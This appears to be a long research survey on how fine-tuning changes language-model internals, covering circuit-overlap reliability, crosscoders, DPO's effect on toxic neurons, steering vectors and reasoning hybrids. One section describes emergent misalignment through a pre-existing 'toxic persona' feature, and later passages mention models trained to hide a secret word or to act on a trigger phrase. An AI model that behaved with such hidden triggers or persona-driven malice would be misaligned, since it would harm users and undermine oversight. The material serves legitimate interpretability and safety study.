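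RL seems better at extending a model's ability to combine skills than at creating it, though other studies disagree about how much of that ability the model needs to start with. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL enabled a model to solve algebra chains of three to five parts if earlier SFT had included two-part chains, but it achieved nothing if the model had learned only the separate skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL on separate mathematical skills rarely helped with problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues' starting model could already solve many of the two-function problems given enough attempts, so RL had some correct solutions to reward. That may reconcile these results, and it fits Qu's finding that RL fails when a model never produces a complete solution.

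Models trained with RL have combined skills in new ways in several settings. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on two-part problems and tested them on three-part ones, where a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5% after ordinary RL. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained with RL on Countdown reused parts of solutions in arrangements they hadn't seen in training. But in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that could combine coding skills after RL remained near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different kind of solution.

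### Four kinds of novelty

These cases involve different changes, and the evidence for each kind has a different weakness.

| Kind | What is new | Main cases | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | A head or MLP layer takes on a function it lacked | Emergent reasoning heads | The heads may have had the same function before |
| Connections | A component uses the output of a different component | Countdown after conversion to diffusion; recall circuits for new facts | Edge rankings vary with the prompts and settings |
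| Stored content | The weights hold information that was absent | Facts about fictional people | The model may retrieve it with old machinery |
| Combinations | The model uses old skills together in a new way | Nested string functions; rewriting shortcuts | The evidence comes only from outputs |

The kinds can overlap. Learning the new facts involved some new connections, and skipping an intermediate step probably requires them too. Nested functions may not require new connections, since the model can write down the result of one skill and use it in the next. Every internal mechanism could then be old, even though the base model would almost never produce the whole solution.

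## How reliable circuit comparisons are

Many results so far come from counting the heads or edges that two circuits share. For example, Rojas Nunez and colleagues' SFT model kept 52% of its original circuit, and their RL model kept 68%. Such figures mean little unless we know how much two circuits overlap without fine-tuning. Circuit searches are noisy, so searching one model twice can produce two different circuits. Circuits for unrelated tasks can also overlap heavily, because some parts of a model contribute to nearly everything it does.

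A before-and-after comparison therefore needs three baselines from the unchanged base model. Researchers can get them by repeating the circuit search with new prompts, with another search method, and on a different task.

### What an overlap of half can mean

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

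Suppose a model has 10,000 edges, and a researcher keeps the top 5% before fine-tuning and again afterwards. The two circuits have 500 edges each and share 250, which gives a Jaccard index of 250/750, or 0.33. Two random sets of 500 edges would share only about 25, but the larger overlap doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning kept half of the mechanism and built the other half.

Whether that is right depends on the baselines. A rough score that uses two of them is

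(before and after − different task) / (new prompts − different task),

where each term is a number of shared edges. A score of 1 means that the circuits from before and after fine-tuning are as similar as two searches of one unchanged model. A score of 0 means that they are no more similar than circuits for different tasks. The baselines in this table are invented.

| Case | Before and after | Same model, new prompts | Same model, different task | Score |
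|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 260 | 50 | 0.95 |
| B | 250 | 475 | 50 | 0.47 |
| C | 250 | 475 | 240 | 0.04 |

In case A, the search can't detect any real change because it loses nearly half of the edges even when the model stays the same. In case B, the search is reliable, and fine-tuning did replace much of the circuit. In case C, the 250 shared edges are about as many as any two tasks share, so they aren't evidence that this task's mechanism survived. If the two baselines were equal, the score would be undefined and the overlap would provide no information about the task.

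### Searching the same model twice

To measure the noise, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 random resamples of the prompts for each task and repeated the search on each resample. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were the names task, the later-year task and subject-verb agreement.

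The average Jaccard index between two resamples was 0.561. Circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges, so more than a quarter of each circuit's edges differed even though the model was the same. The base and instruction-tuned Llama models were about equally unstable.

An individual edge's measured effect varies widely between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, the fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The search ranks edges by the average of these scores, so the noise affects which edges end up in the circuit.

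Changing the search settings had an even larger effect. On the later-year task, two versions of the search on the instruction-tuned Llama found circuits of 28 and 10 edges with a Jaccard index of 0.086, or three shared edges. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither was clearly the better explanation. On the names task, the lowest index was 0.071, but those circuits had fewer than ten edges each and disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, so the low overlap mostly shows that inaccurate circuits can differ from each other.

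Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. They also distinguish instability from non-identifiability, in which several circuits fit the evidence equally well and no amount of data can single one out. Their experiments measure instability, some of which may come from noise that a better method could remove.

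Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, removed some of it by changing how the search scores edges. As the input moves in small steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, EAP-IG uses only an activation's total change and the average slope. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the slope at each step by the change during that step:

score = Σₖ slopeₖ × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ),

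where aₖ is the activation at step k. Suppose an activation stays at 0 for the first half of the path, where the slope is 4, then rises to 1 in the second half, where the slope is 1. The steep part never mattered, because the activation wasn't moving. CEAP gives a score of 1, while EAP-IG gives 2.5. When Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

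Noise on this scale affects some of the earlier results more than others. Resampling is unlikely to explain why Kong and colleagues' Countdown circuits shared so few edges, since the same search on the same pair of models found far more shared edges for the names task. The difference between SFT and RL in Rojas Nunez and colleagues' study is much less secure. Their search could be more or less noisy than the edge searches, and repeating it on the original model would show which.

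### Circuits that mix several mechanisms

The wording of the prompts also matters, but the evidence on how much is mixed. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits changed less when they paraphrased the prompts, with an average index of 0.799, than when they resampled the data. But when Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits barely overlapped. Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the prompts for that task. They also averaged over whole datasets, and an average can be stable even when it combines two quite different circuits.

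*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) produced such a hidden mixture on purpose. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes task. The boxes circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. The researchers then searched for a single circuit using a dataset that was half addition and half boxes. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, and 98% of its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit is one mechanism.

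The same thing can happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another, allowing for noise in the test prompts.

| Does each circuit work on the other variant? | Pairs | Median Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Both do | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one does | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither does | 7 | 0.45 |

The overlap was around half whether or not the circuits could replace each other, so overlap is a poor guide to whether they do the same job. Most of this evidence comes from the boxes task, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This agrees with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that models rely on different retrieval mechanisms at different places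 in a list.

Averaging also creates a problem for before-and-after comparisons. If fine-tuning mainly helped with questions about the middle of the list, the average circuit would give more weight to the mechanisms the model uses for those questions. Its edges would then change even if all of those mechanisms existed before fine-tuning.

### Different tasks that share most of their heads

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) presents the most serious problem for arguments from overlap. It compares GPT-2 Medium's circuit for the names task with its circuit for a task in which the model reads the colours of three objects and has to name the colour of one. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits combined, 25 (78%) were in both, four were only in the names circuit and three were only in the colours circuit.

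About 86% of the heads in the names circuit were also in the circuit for a different task. On the boxes task, 75% of Llama-7B's circuit reappeared after arithmetic training. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the models differ and the boxes figure counts only heads that stayed in the same group. But if two tasks in one model can share this many heads, a similar overlap before and after fine-tuning doesn't show that the model kept its mechanism for one particular task, because it might have kept only the general-purpose parts.

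The names and colours tasks have a lot in common, since in both the model detects a repeated word and then copies one item from a list. Less similar tasks shared far fewer components. Of the 18 components in the later-year circuit, 3 were in the names circuit and 4 were in the colours circuit. A circuit for naming capital cities shared 4 of its 16 components with the names circuit and 4 with the colours circuit. The measured overlap therefore depends heavily on which tasks are compared. For the boxes study, the most informative baseline would be another task in which Llama looks something up in a list.

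*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured overlap between tasks more broadly, using six tasks and five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers took the top 10% of heads and MLP layers for each prompt, then kept those that appeared for at least half of a task's prompts. With EAP-IG, circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did, since the index was only 0.23 between circuits found for the same task by EAP-IG and by another method, relevance patching.

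They also tested whether each circuit was specific to its task. Ablating a task's EAP-IG circuit hurt performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. Yet the model lost, on average, 56% more of its original accuracy when a task's circuit was ablated than when a random set of the same size and mix of components was. Outperforming random circuits therefore doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task.

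Much of the overlap comes from MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were MLP layers. The boxes and names studies counted only attention heads, so this overlap affects them less. Searching for individual MLP neurons gave much more specific circuits, with a gap of 29.4 points instead of 0.7, but the neurons rarely recurred across prompts. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons important for one prompt were also important for at least half of the others.

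Low overlap can also mislead. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten most important heads for the names task and for the colours task in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and the two lists had no heads in common. But at least five heads on the names list did the same job in both tasks. A larger model has more heads that can do each job, so fine-tuning could shift a job from one head to another without changing the procedure.

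A head can also be missing from a circuit because it gets the wrong input. On the colours task, GPT-2 Medium gave the right answer only 49.6% of the time, and the four heads found only in the names circuit contributed little. When Merullo and colleagues forced those heads to attend to the wrong colours, the heads suppressed them and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong, so this doesn't show that the model could have computed it. But if fine-tuning changed earlier layers so that they supplied it, a search would find four new heads in the colours circuit, even though those heads could already suppress wrong colours before fine-tuning.

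### Controls that make a comparison stronger

Random-circuit controls rule out the possibility that any set of heads of the same size would have done as well. Several fine-tuning studies include such a control. Prakash and colleagues ran random circuits on the boxes task, Gupta and colleagues reset random heads, and Kong and colleagues ablated random edges. Wang and colleagues also addressed resampling by repeating their circuit search on the pretrained model with altered prompts.

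Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods make different assumptions. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) searched automatically for GPT-2 small's names circuit and found 61 heads. They included 25 of the 26 heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand, while a random choice of 61 heads would include about 11. The other 36 heads have no known role. Heads listed as "new" after fine-tuning could easily be extras like these.

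Another approach is to compare what two models represent instead of which parts they use. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which shouldn't alter its procedure. They then test whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other model. With two such tests in each of n rounds, the score is

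congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|,

where s is the number of tests in which the model's own variant was at least as close. If the models use the same procedure, the variant should win about half the time, so s is about n and the score is near 1. If the variant always wins, s is 2n and the score is 0.

They checked this on small transformers that they had programmed to detect whether a list was a permutation of the numbers 1 to 10. Programs that sorted the list had an average congruity of 0.01 with programs that counted duplicates. On the names task, average congruity was 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

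Sun and Toneva tested separately pretrained models. A base model and its fine-tuned version would be harder to compare because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the activations may stay similar even if a small but important part of the procedure changes. The method also requires a circuit as input, so it is still affected by some of the instability it is meant to avoid.

The most direct evidence comes from changing a signal inside the model and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. Gupta and colleagues did this in their weight-copying experiment, as did Prakash and colleagues in their tests of what the heads carry. Senthil Kumar combined such a test with a random baseline for overlap, training LoRA adapters to concentrate a behaviour into as few edges as possible, across four behaviours and eight models. The original model's circuit contained a median of 100%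 of the edges that remained, compared with 8% for a random set the size of the original circuit. This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems because the procedure repeatedly removed the lowest-ranked edges.

Senthil Kumar also points out that overlap can't show that the computation stayed the same, because training changed the weights. For the names task, the study therefore altered the signal that the S-inhibition heads are thought to carry. Altering it flipped the answer as predicted in 93% of cases in the trained circuit and in 64.5% on the same edges in the original model, compared with 3% for a random set of edges. This is good evidence that the edges already carried the signal before training, and that training made the answer depend on them more.

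## Features before and after chat and safety training

Comparing two models' circuits shows which components they use, while comparing their features shows what information those components read and write. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that stands for a concept, such as profanity or a request for a summary. If fine-tuning only makes an existing feature more or less active, the base model already had that part of the mechanism, but if the fine-tuned model has a feature that the base model lacks, training probably built something new. Researchers have made this comparison mostly for chat and safety training.

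### Toxic neurons after preference training

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, an early example, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium to write less toxic text. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other, while limiting drift from the original model.

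To see what DPO changed, they treated each MLP layer as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ.

Here x is the residual stream. Neuron i becomes active when x points in a similar direction to its key vector kᵢ, and it then adds its value vector vᵢ to the stream. The function σ keeps large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps most negative ones to near zero. The researchers trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then looked for the value vectors closest to the probe's direction. Several of these promoted swear words. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's stream cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

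DPO cut the score to 0.208 but hardly changed the toxic value vectors. Their cosine similarity with the originals, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, stayed above 0.99. Instead, tiny changes in many earlier neurons added up to an offset that moved the stream x away from the toxic key vectors, so the toxic neurons became less active. Multiplying seven of those key vectors by ten raised the score back to 0.458.

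This change was spread across the layers, unlike the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues suggest this may be because DPO limits how far the model drifts from its starting point, which discourages large changes in any one place.

The experiment with seven neurons shows that the toxic neurons still work. It doesn't show that DPO reduced toxicity mainly by quieting them, because amplifying them might make any version of GPT-2 swear. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, 2024) later tested this directly by setting the 256 most toxic neurons in each of four original models to their average activations after DPO. The table gives the toxicity scores, which come from a different classifier.

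| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral and about 3% in the other two models. The rest comes from small shifts across the whole network. In each model, slightly more than half of the neurons pushed the residual stream less towards toxicity after DPO, and the others pushed it more. Yang and colleagues sorted the first group into four smaller ones, according to whether a neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Patching all four groups together nearly matched or exceeded DPO's effect.

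That last result is less impressive than it looks, because the four groups contain about 239,000 neurons in Llama and the researchers selected them for changes that reduce toxicity. A second experiment is more useful because it didn't involve DPO. The researchers changed the activations of 55% of the original model's neurons by 1% each, using the toxicity probe to decide whether to raise or lower each one. Toxicity fell at least as far as with DPO in all four models, though the text matched reference passages somewhat less well. A direction already present in the original model is therefore enough to reproduce DPO's effect on toxicity.

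The two studies disagree about how DPO works, but both conclude that the model can still produce toxic text. Yang and colleagues describe its harmful capabilities as "thinly masked".

### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

A probe finds only the concept that researchers train it to find. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches more broadly. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few features, chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. A crosscoder does this for two models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, applied crosscoders to the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Leaving out constant terms, the crosscoder approximates the two models' activations as

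h_base(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ,base and h_chat(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ,chat.

The number fⱼ(x) is how active feature j is on text x, and it is the same for both models. The vectors dⱼ,base and dⱼ,chat are the feature's directions in each model. If a feature is no use for rebuilding the base model's activations, its base vector should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this by comparing the lengths of the two vectors:

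Δⱼ = ½ × [1 + (‖dⱼ,chat‖ − ‖dⱼ,base‖) / max(‖dⱼ,chat‖, ‖dⱼ,base‖)].

If the chat vector has length 2 and the base vector has length 0.1, then Δ = ½ × (1 + 1.9/2) = 0.975. Vectors of equal length give Δ = 0.5. Researchers call a feature "chat-only" if it scores above 0.9 and "shared" if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

With the original way of training crosscoders, 3,176 features counted as chat-only. Minder and colleagues found that most of them were artefacts rather than features created by chat training.

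### Why shared features can look new

The original method keeps the number of active features low by adding a penalty to the training loss. For each feature, the penalty is proportional to

fⱼ(x) × (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖).

Complete shrinkage is one way a crosscoder can make a shared feature look chat-only. It happens when a feature is present in both models but weaker in the base model. Keeping a base vector for the feature improves the reconstruction only slightly, so the sparsity penalty can push that vector to zero. The feature's contribution to the base model's activations then ends up in the crosscoder's reconstruction error.

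In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into separate features for the two models. Suppose a concept has an activation of 3 and a vector of length 1 in each model. A single shared feature has a sparsity penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature have a combined penalty of 3 × (0 + 1) + 3 × (1 + 0) = 6. Both options reconstruct the activations equally well, so training does not favor the accurate shared feature.

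To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues took each chat-only feature and calculated the multiple of its chat vector that best explained the base model's activations, and the multiple that best explained the chat model's. They then divided the first by the second. A ratio near 0, such as 0.05, means the feature is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means both models have it. They calculated one ratio from the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, which reveals shrinkage, and another from the part it rebuilt, which reveals decoupling. Most of the 3,176 features failed at least one test.

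They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text instead of penalizing vector length. Splitting a concept into two features therefore uses two of those activations instead of one. Most of the chat-only features this crosscoder found passed both tests.

These features make sense for a chatbot. Some are active on requests for harmful instructions, and one on unethical requests based on stereotypes. Others respond to false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, or instructions about answer length. About 40% are active mainly on the special tokens that separate the user's turns from the model's.

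The features also affect the output. Minder and colleagues fed the base model's middle-layer activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's normal ones. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, compared with 6% for the bottom half. Using the chat version of every feature closed 78% of the gap near the start, but only 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, the information the crosscoder missed closed slightly more of the gap than the information it captured. A list of chat-only features therefore leaves out much of what chat training changed.

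Even the features that passed the tests may not be new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature created by chat training from an existing one that has become active in different places. Suppose the base model has a refusal direction that is active when a character in a story turns down a request. If chat training makes the same direction active on dangerous questions, the crosscoder may list a chat-only feature for those questions, even though the base model already had the concept.

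### A villain the model already knew

The best-known evidence that fine-tuning uses existing features concerns a harmful side effect. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance.

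To find what caused the misalignment, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from pretraining text and applied it to GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activation had increased most on 44 test questions. They then added each of these to the original model's activations and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

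The strongest of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary documents, it is most active on the words of morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Many of the other nine related to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to write many kinds of characters, including villains. A villain gives bad advice, so training on bad advice makes the villain feature more active, which also brings out the villain's other habits. This fits their finding that RL causes the same problem, since a reward is only a number and seems to carry far too little information to build a whole personality from scratch. Versions of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned after SFT as versions with it, so the effect can't just be the loss of safety training.

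The choice of SAE biases the analysis towards this conclusion. It learned its dictionary from pretraining text, so a direction created by fine-tuning would either be missing or appear as a mixture of old features. The steering experiments show that an old direction is enough to cause misalignment, but they don't show that fine-tuning relied on that direction alone. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models.

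In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. That feature was exceptional, and only a fifth of the candidates they had chosen for their meaning had any such effect. As a control, they steered the other three models with features picked at random from those that had changed most. The average misalignment rate was at most 0.2% for these random features, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the chosen candidates.

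Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers based on the same content did. The effect of training text evidently depends on its form as well as on the features it activates.

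Finding the structure before any harmful training would be better evidence that it came first. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, did this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf ran the model on identical responses after two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other describing the same speaker as cautious. The differences in the model's activations gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, and the four sets overlapped far more than random ones would.

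Removing these directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to the model before this fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is strong evidence that the directions already existed and could cause the behaviour. There is weaker evidence that fine-tuning needs them specifically for *broad* misalignment, because removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. Nadaf used an instruction-tuned model, so the directions may have formed during instruction tuning instead of pretraining.

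Harmful fine-tuning may do more than strengthen an existing persona. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether it also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. The paper proposes training on harmful data while preserving the base model's questionnaire answers for other personas. If the assistant still became harmful, the shift in persona could occur without that damage.

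### Looking for small changes

Ordinary crosscoders often miss changes like these. Narrow fine-tuning alters a model's activations only slightly, so a crosscoder that can use just a few features at a time spends them on what the two models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences and add a term to the training loss:

L_Δ = ‖(b − a) − (W_ft − W_base) z_Δ‖².

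The vectors a and b are the activations of the base and fine-tuned models, and z_Δ holds the activations of the reserved features. The matrices W_ft and W_base contain those features' directions in each model. The reserved features must predict the difference between the models without the shared ones. The training data also include the two models' responses to ordinary prompts, where the effects of fine-tuning are easier to see.

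Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models that other researchers had fine-tuned to have unusual behaviours, such as believing a false fact, hiding a secret word or giving reckless financial advice. The method found a feature that controlled the behaviour in all ten models. The best rival crosscoder found one in six, and BatchTopK in four or five. The method also doesn't seem to find differences where there are none. When they compared two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, every reserved feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506 on a scale where 0.5 means equally strong in both.

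Kassem and colleagues also added the features they had found to the base models' activations. This made the base models give misaligned answers, which they interpret as a sign that the capability was already there but inactive. Another of their results casts doubt on that inference. One fine-tuned model had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The base model rejected the claim, but endorsed it when the researchers added the corresponding feature. This doesn't show that the base model already believed the claim, because the feature's direction came from training that included the fine-tuned model and could have carried the new information into the base model. Steering a base model is much stronger evidence of an old capability when the vector comes from the base model alone, as Nadaf's did.

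### Fine-tuning that adds almost the same vector every time

Some fine-tuning is so simple that a single vector can replace it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) studied models that draw conclusions from facts scattered across their training data. In one task, Gemma 3 12B learned the distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities, then had to name the city. In another, it learned to choose the riskier of two options, then had to describe its attitude to risk.

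The researchers trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on a single layer, so its additions to the layer's output could vary in up to 64 independent directions. They recorded what it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all 40 vectors lay along the same line, which showed that the adapter had learned to add one direction regardless of the text's subject.

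They then trained a single vector directly, without LoRA. The vector matched or outperformed the adapters on the risk, city and function tasks. In the function task, the model had to describe a function after seeing its inputs and outputs. For the model trained to be cautious, the words closest to the adapter's direction included "lowering", "cautious" and "reductions", and similar words in Chinese and Kannada.

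A constant vector is good evidence of reuse because it does no computation of its own, so anything in the model's behaviour that depends on the prompt has to come from the old weights. In the clearest demonstration, Gemma learned to take risks only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers added the same vector whether or not the trigger was there, and the model still behaved correctly on almost all new examples of the task. The vector seems to have made existing attention heads attend to the trigger, since restoring the heads' original queries removed the effect.

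A vector can still carry new information. For the city task, the researchers added it only at the code name, where it worked rather like a definition. Gemma already contained information about Tokyo, but not the fact that the code name meant Tokyo. The learned vectors were also very different from the obvious direction in the base model, which is the activations for the real name minus those for the code name, and different training runs produced different vectors.

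The result may also depend on training only one layer. Adapters on all layers failed the city and function tests, probably because they overfitted, so this study doesn't show whether ordinary LoRA solves those tasks in the same way. Vectors extracted from the single-layer adapters worked less consistently than the adapters themselves. In the trigger task, neither method taught the model to report that it had a trigger.

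### Tendencies and abilities

Most of these experiments changed how often a model produced a kind of text it could already write. GPT-2 could write non-toxic sentences before DPO, and GPT-4o could have written a villain's lines for a crime story before it was trained on bad advice. Finding old features behind such a change is therefore direct evidence that fine-tuning reuses dispositions, but only indirect evidence about abilities.

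Dispositions can also change quickly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used about 120 examples of secure code to almost completely remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But this doesn't show how hard it would be to teach a model a dangerous task that it fails under every prompt.

The city task comes closer to testing ability, since Gemma had to combine what it had learned about the code name with its knowledge of geography. A fixed vector that raised accuracy on problems the base model usually gets wrong would be more direct evidence. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports something close to this for reasoning, where a trained vector in a single layer recovered a substantial part of the improvement from RL.

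## Rebuilding reasoning models from their base models

Most of the studies so far look for differences between a base model and its trained version, such as emergent attention heads or features that a crosscoder finds in only one of them. Another approach is to make a small change to the base model and see whether it then performs like the trained one. If it does, the base model probably already had most of the mechanisms it needed, because a small change is unlikely to have added them. Researchers have tried this mainly with reasoning models.

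The usual measure of success is the gap recovered:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (trained − base),

where "hybrid" is the score of the base model with the intervention. ORZ-7B, for example, is a reasoning model that its developers made from Qwen2.5-7B by RL. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems in arithmetic, the base model scored 71.5%, a hybrid scored 90.7% and ORZ-7B scored 93.4%. The gap recovered is 19.2/21.9, or about 88%.

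A high recovery figure is evidence about the base model's abilities only if the intervention is too simple to do the reasoning itself. Copying all of ORZ-7B's weights into the base model, for example, would recover 100% of the gap and reveal nothing about what the base model could do. The base score matters too, because a model can score badly just by not stating its answer in the expected form, and then even a crude intervention will recover much of the gap.

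### Steering a base model by category

The ORZ-7B hybrid comes from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025, heavily revised in 2026). Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues divide a reasoning model's skill into the individual steps, such as doing a calculation or breaking up a problem, and the knowledge of when to take each one. In their hybrid, the base model carries out the steps and the trained model determines when.

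To sort the steps into categories, the researchers collected about 430,000 sentences that reasoning models had written while answering questions on many subjects. They averaged the model's activations over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. This autoencoder had only 5 to 50 features, so each had to represent a broad type of sentence. Another language model then read examples of each type and named it. Between 10 and 20 categories were usually enough. ORZ-7B had 15, including "Listing Given Data" and "Performing Calculation Steps". When the researchers retrained its autoencoder from five random starting points, about 93% of the categories matched between runs.

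Next, they had the base model read the trained model's solutions and marked each token that the base model would not have chosen. They used these positions to train one steering vector per category, so that adding the vector made the base model more likely to predict the trained model's token. A small extra network set the strength. At position p, in category c, the base model's activation h_p changes by

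α(h_p, c) · V_c,

where V_c is the category's vector and α is the strength.

When the hybrid answers a new question, the base model generates the text and the trained model processes the same text. Where the two models predict different next tokens, the autoencoder uses the trained model's activations to pick a category, and the hybrid adds the matching vector. Everywhere else, the base model runs as normal. The hybrids for RL-trained models steered only about 5 to 12% of tokens.

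In one example, the problem was to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic that stays between −1 and 1. The 32-billion-parameter base model got it wrong. The hybrid first got 1, wrote that this looked too low, then tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1 and reached the right answer, 17.

### RL-trained and distilled models

Venhoff and colleagues built hybrids for nine pairs of models. The four ORZ models were trained with RL alone, the four R1-Distill models were trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B was trained with SFT and then RL. The first three columns of numbers in the table are GSM8K scores. The others show the gap recovered on GSM8K, MATH500 (500 harder competition problems) and 1,000 further problems from the same source as MATH500.

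| Trained model | Base | Hybrid | Trained | Gap recovered, GSM8K | MATH500 | Further problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 25.0 | 43.2 | 47.0 | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| ORZ-1.5B | 51.9 | 68.1 | 74.7 | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| ORZ-7B | 71.5 | 90.7 | 93.4 | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| ORZ-32B | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 74.0 | 73.5 | 90.8 | −3% | 6% | −9% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 45.6 | 44.0 | 94.3 | −3% | 1% | −6% |
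| R1-Distill-14B | 77.3 | 81.7 | 97.2 | 22% | 18% | 15% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| QwQ-32B | 69.7 | 77.9 | 97.9 | 29% | 14% | 16% |

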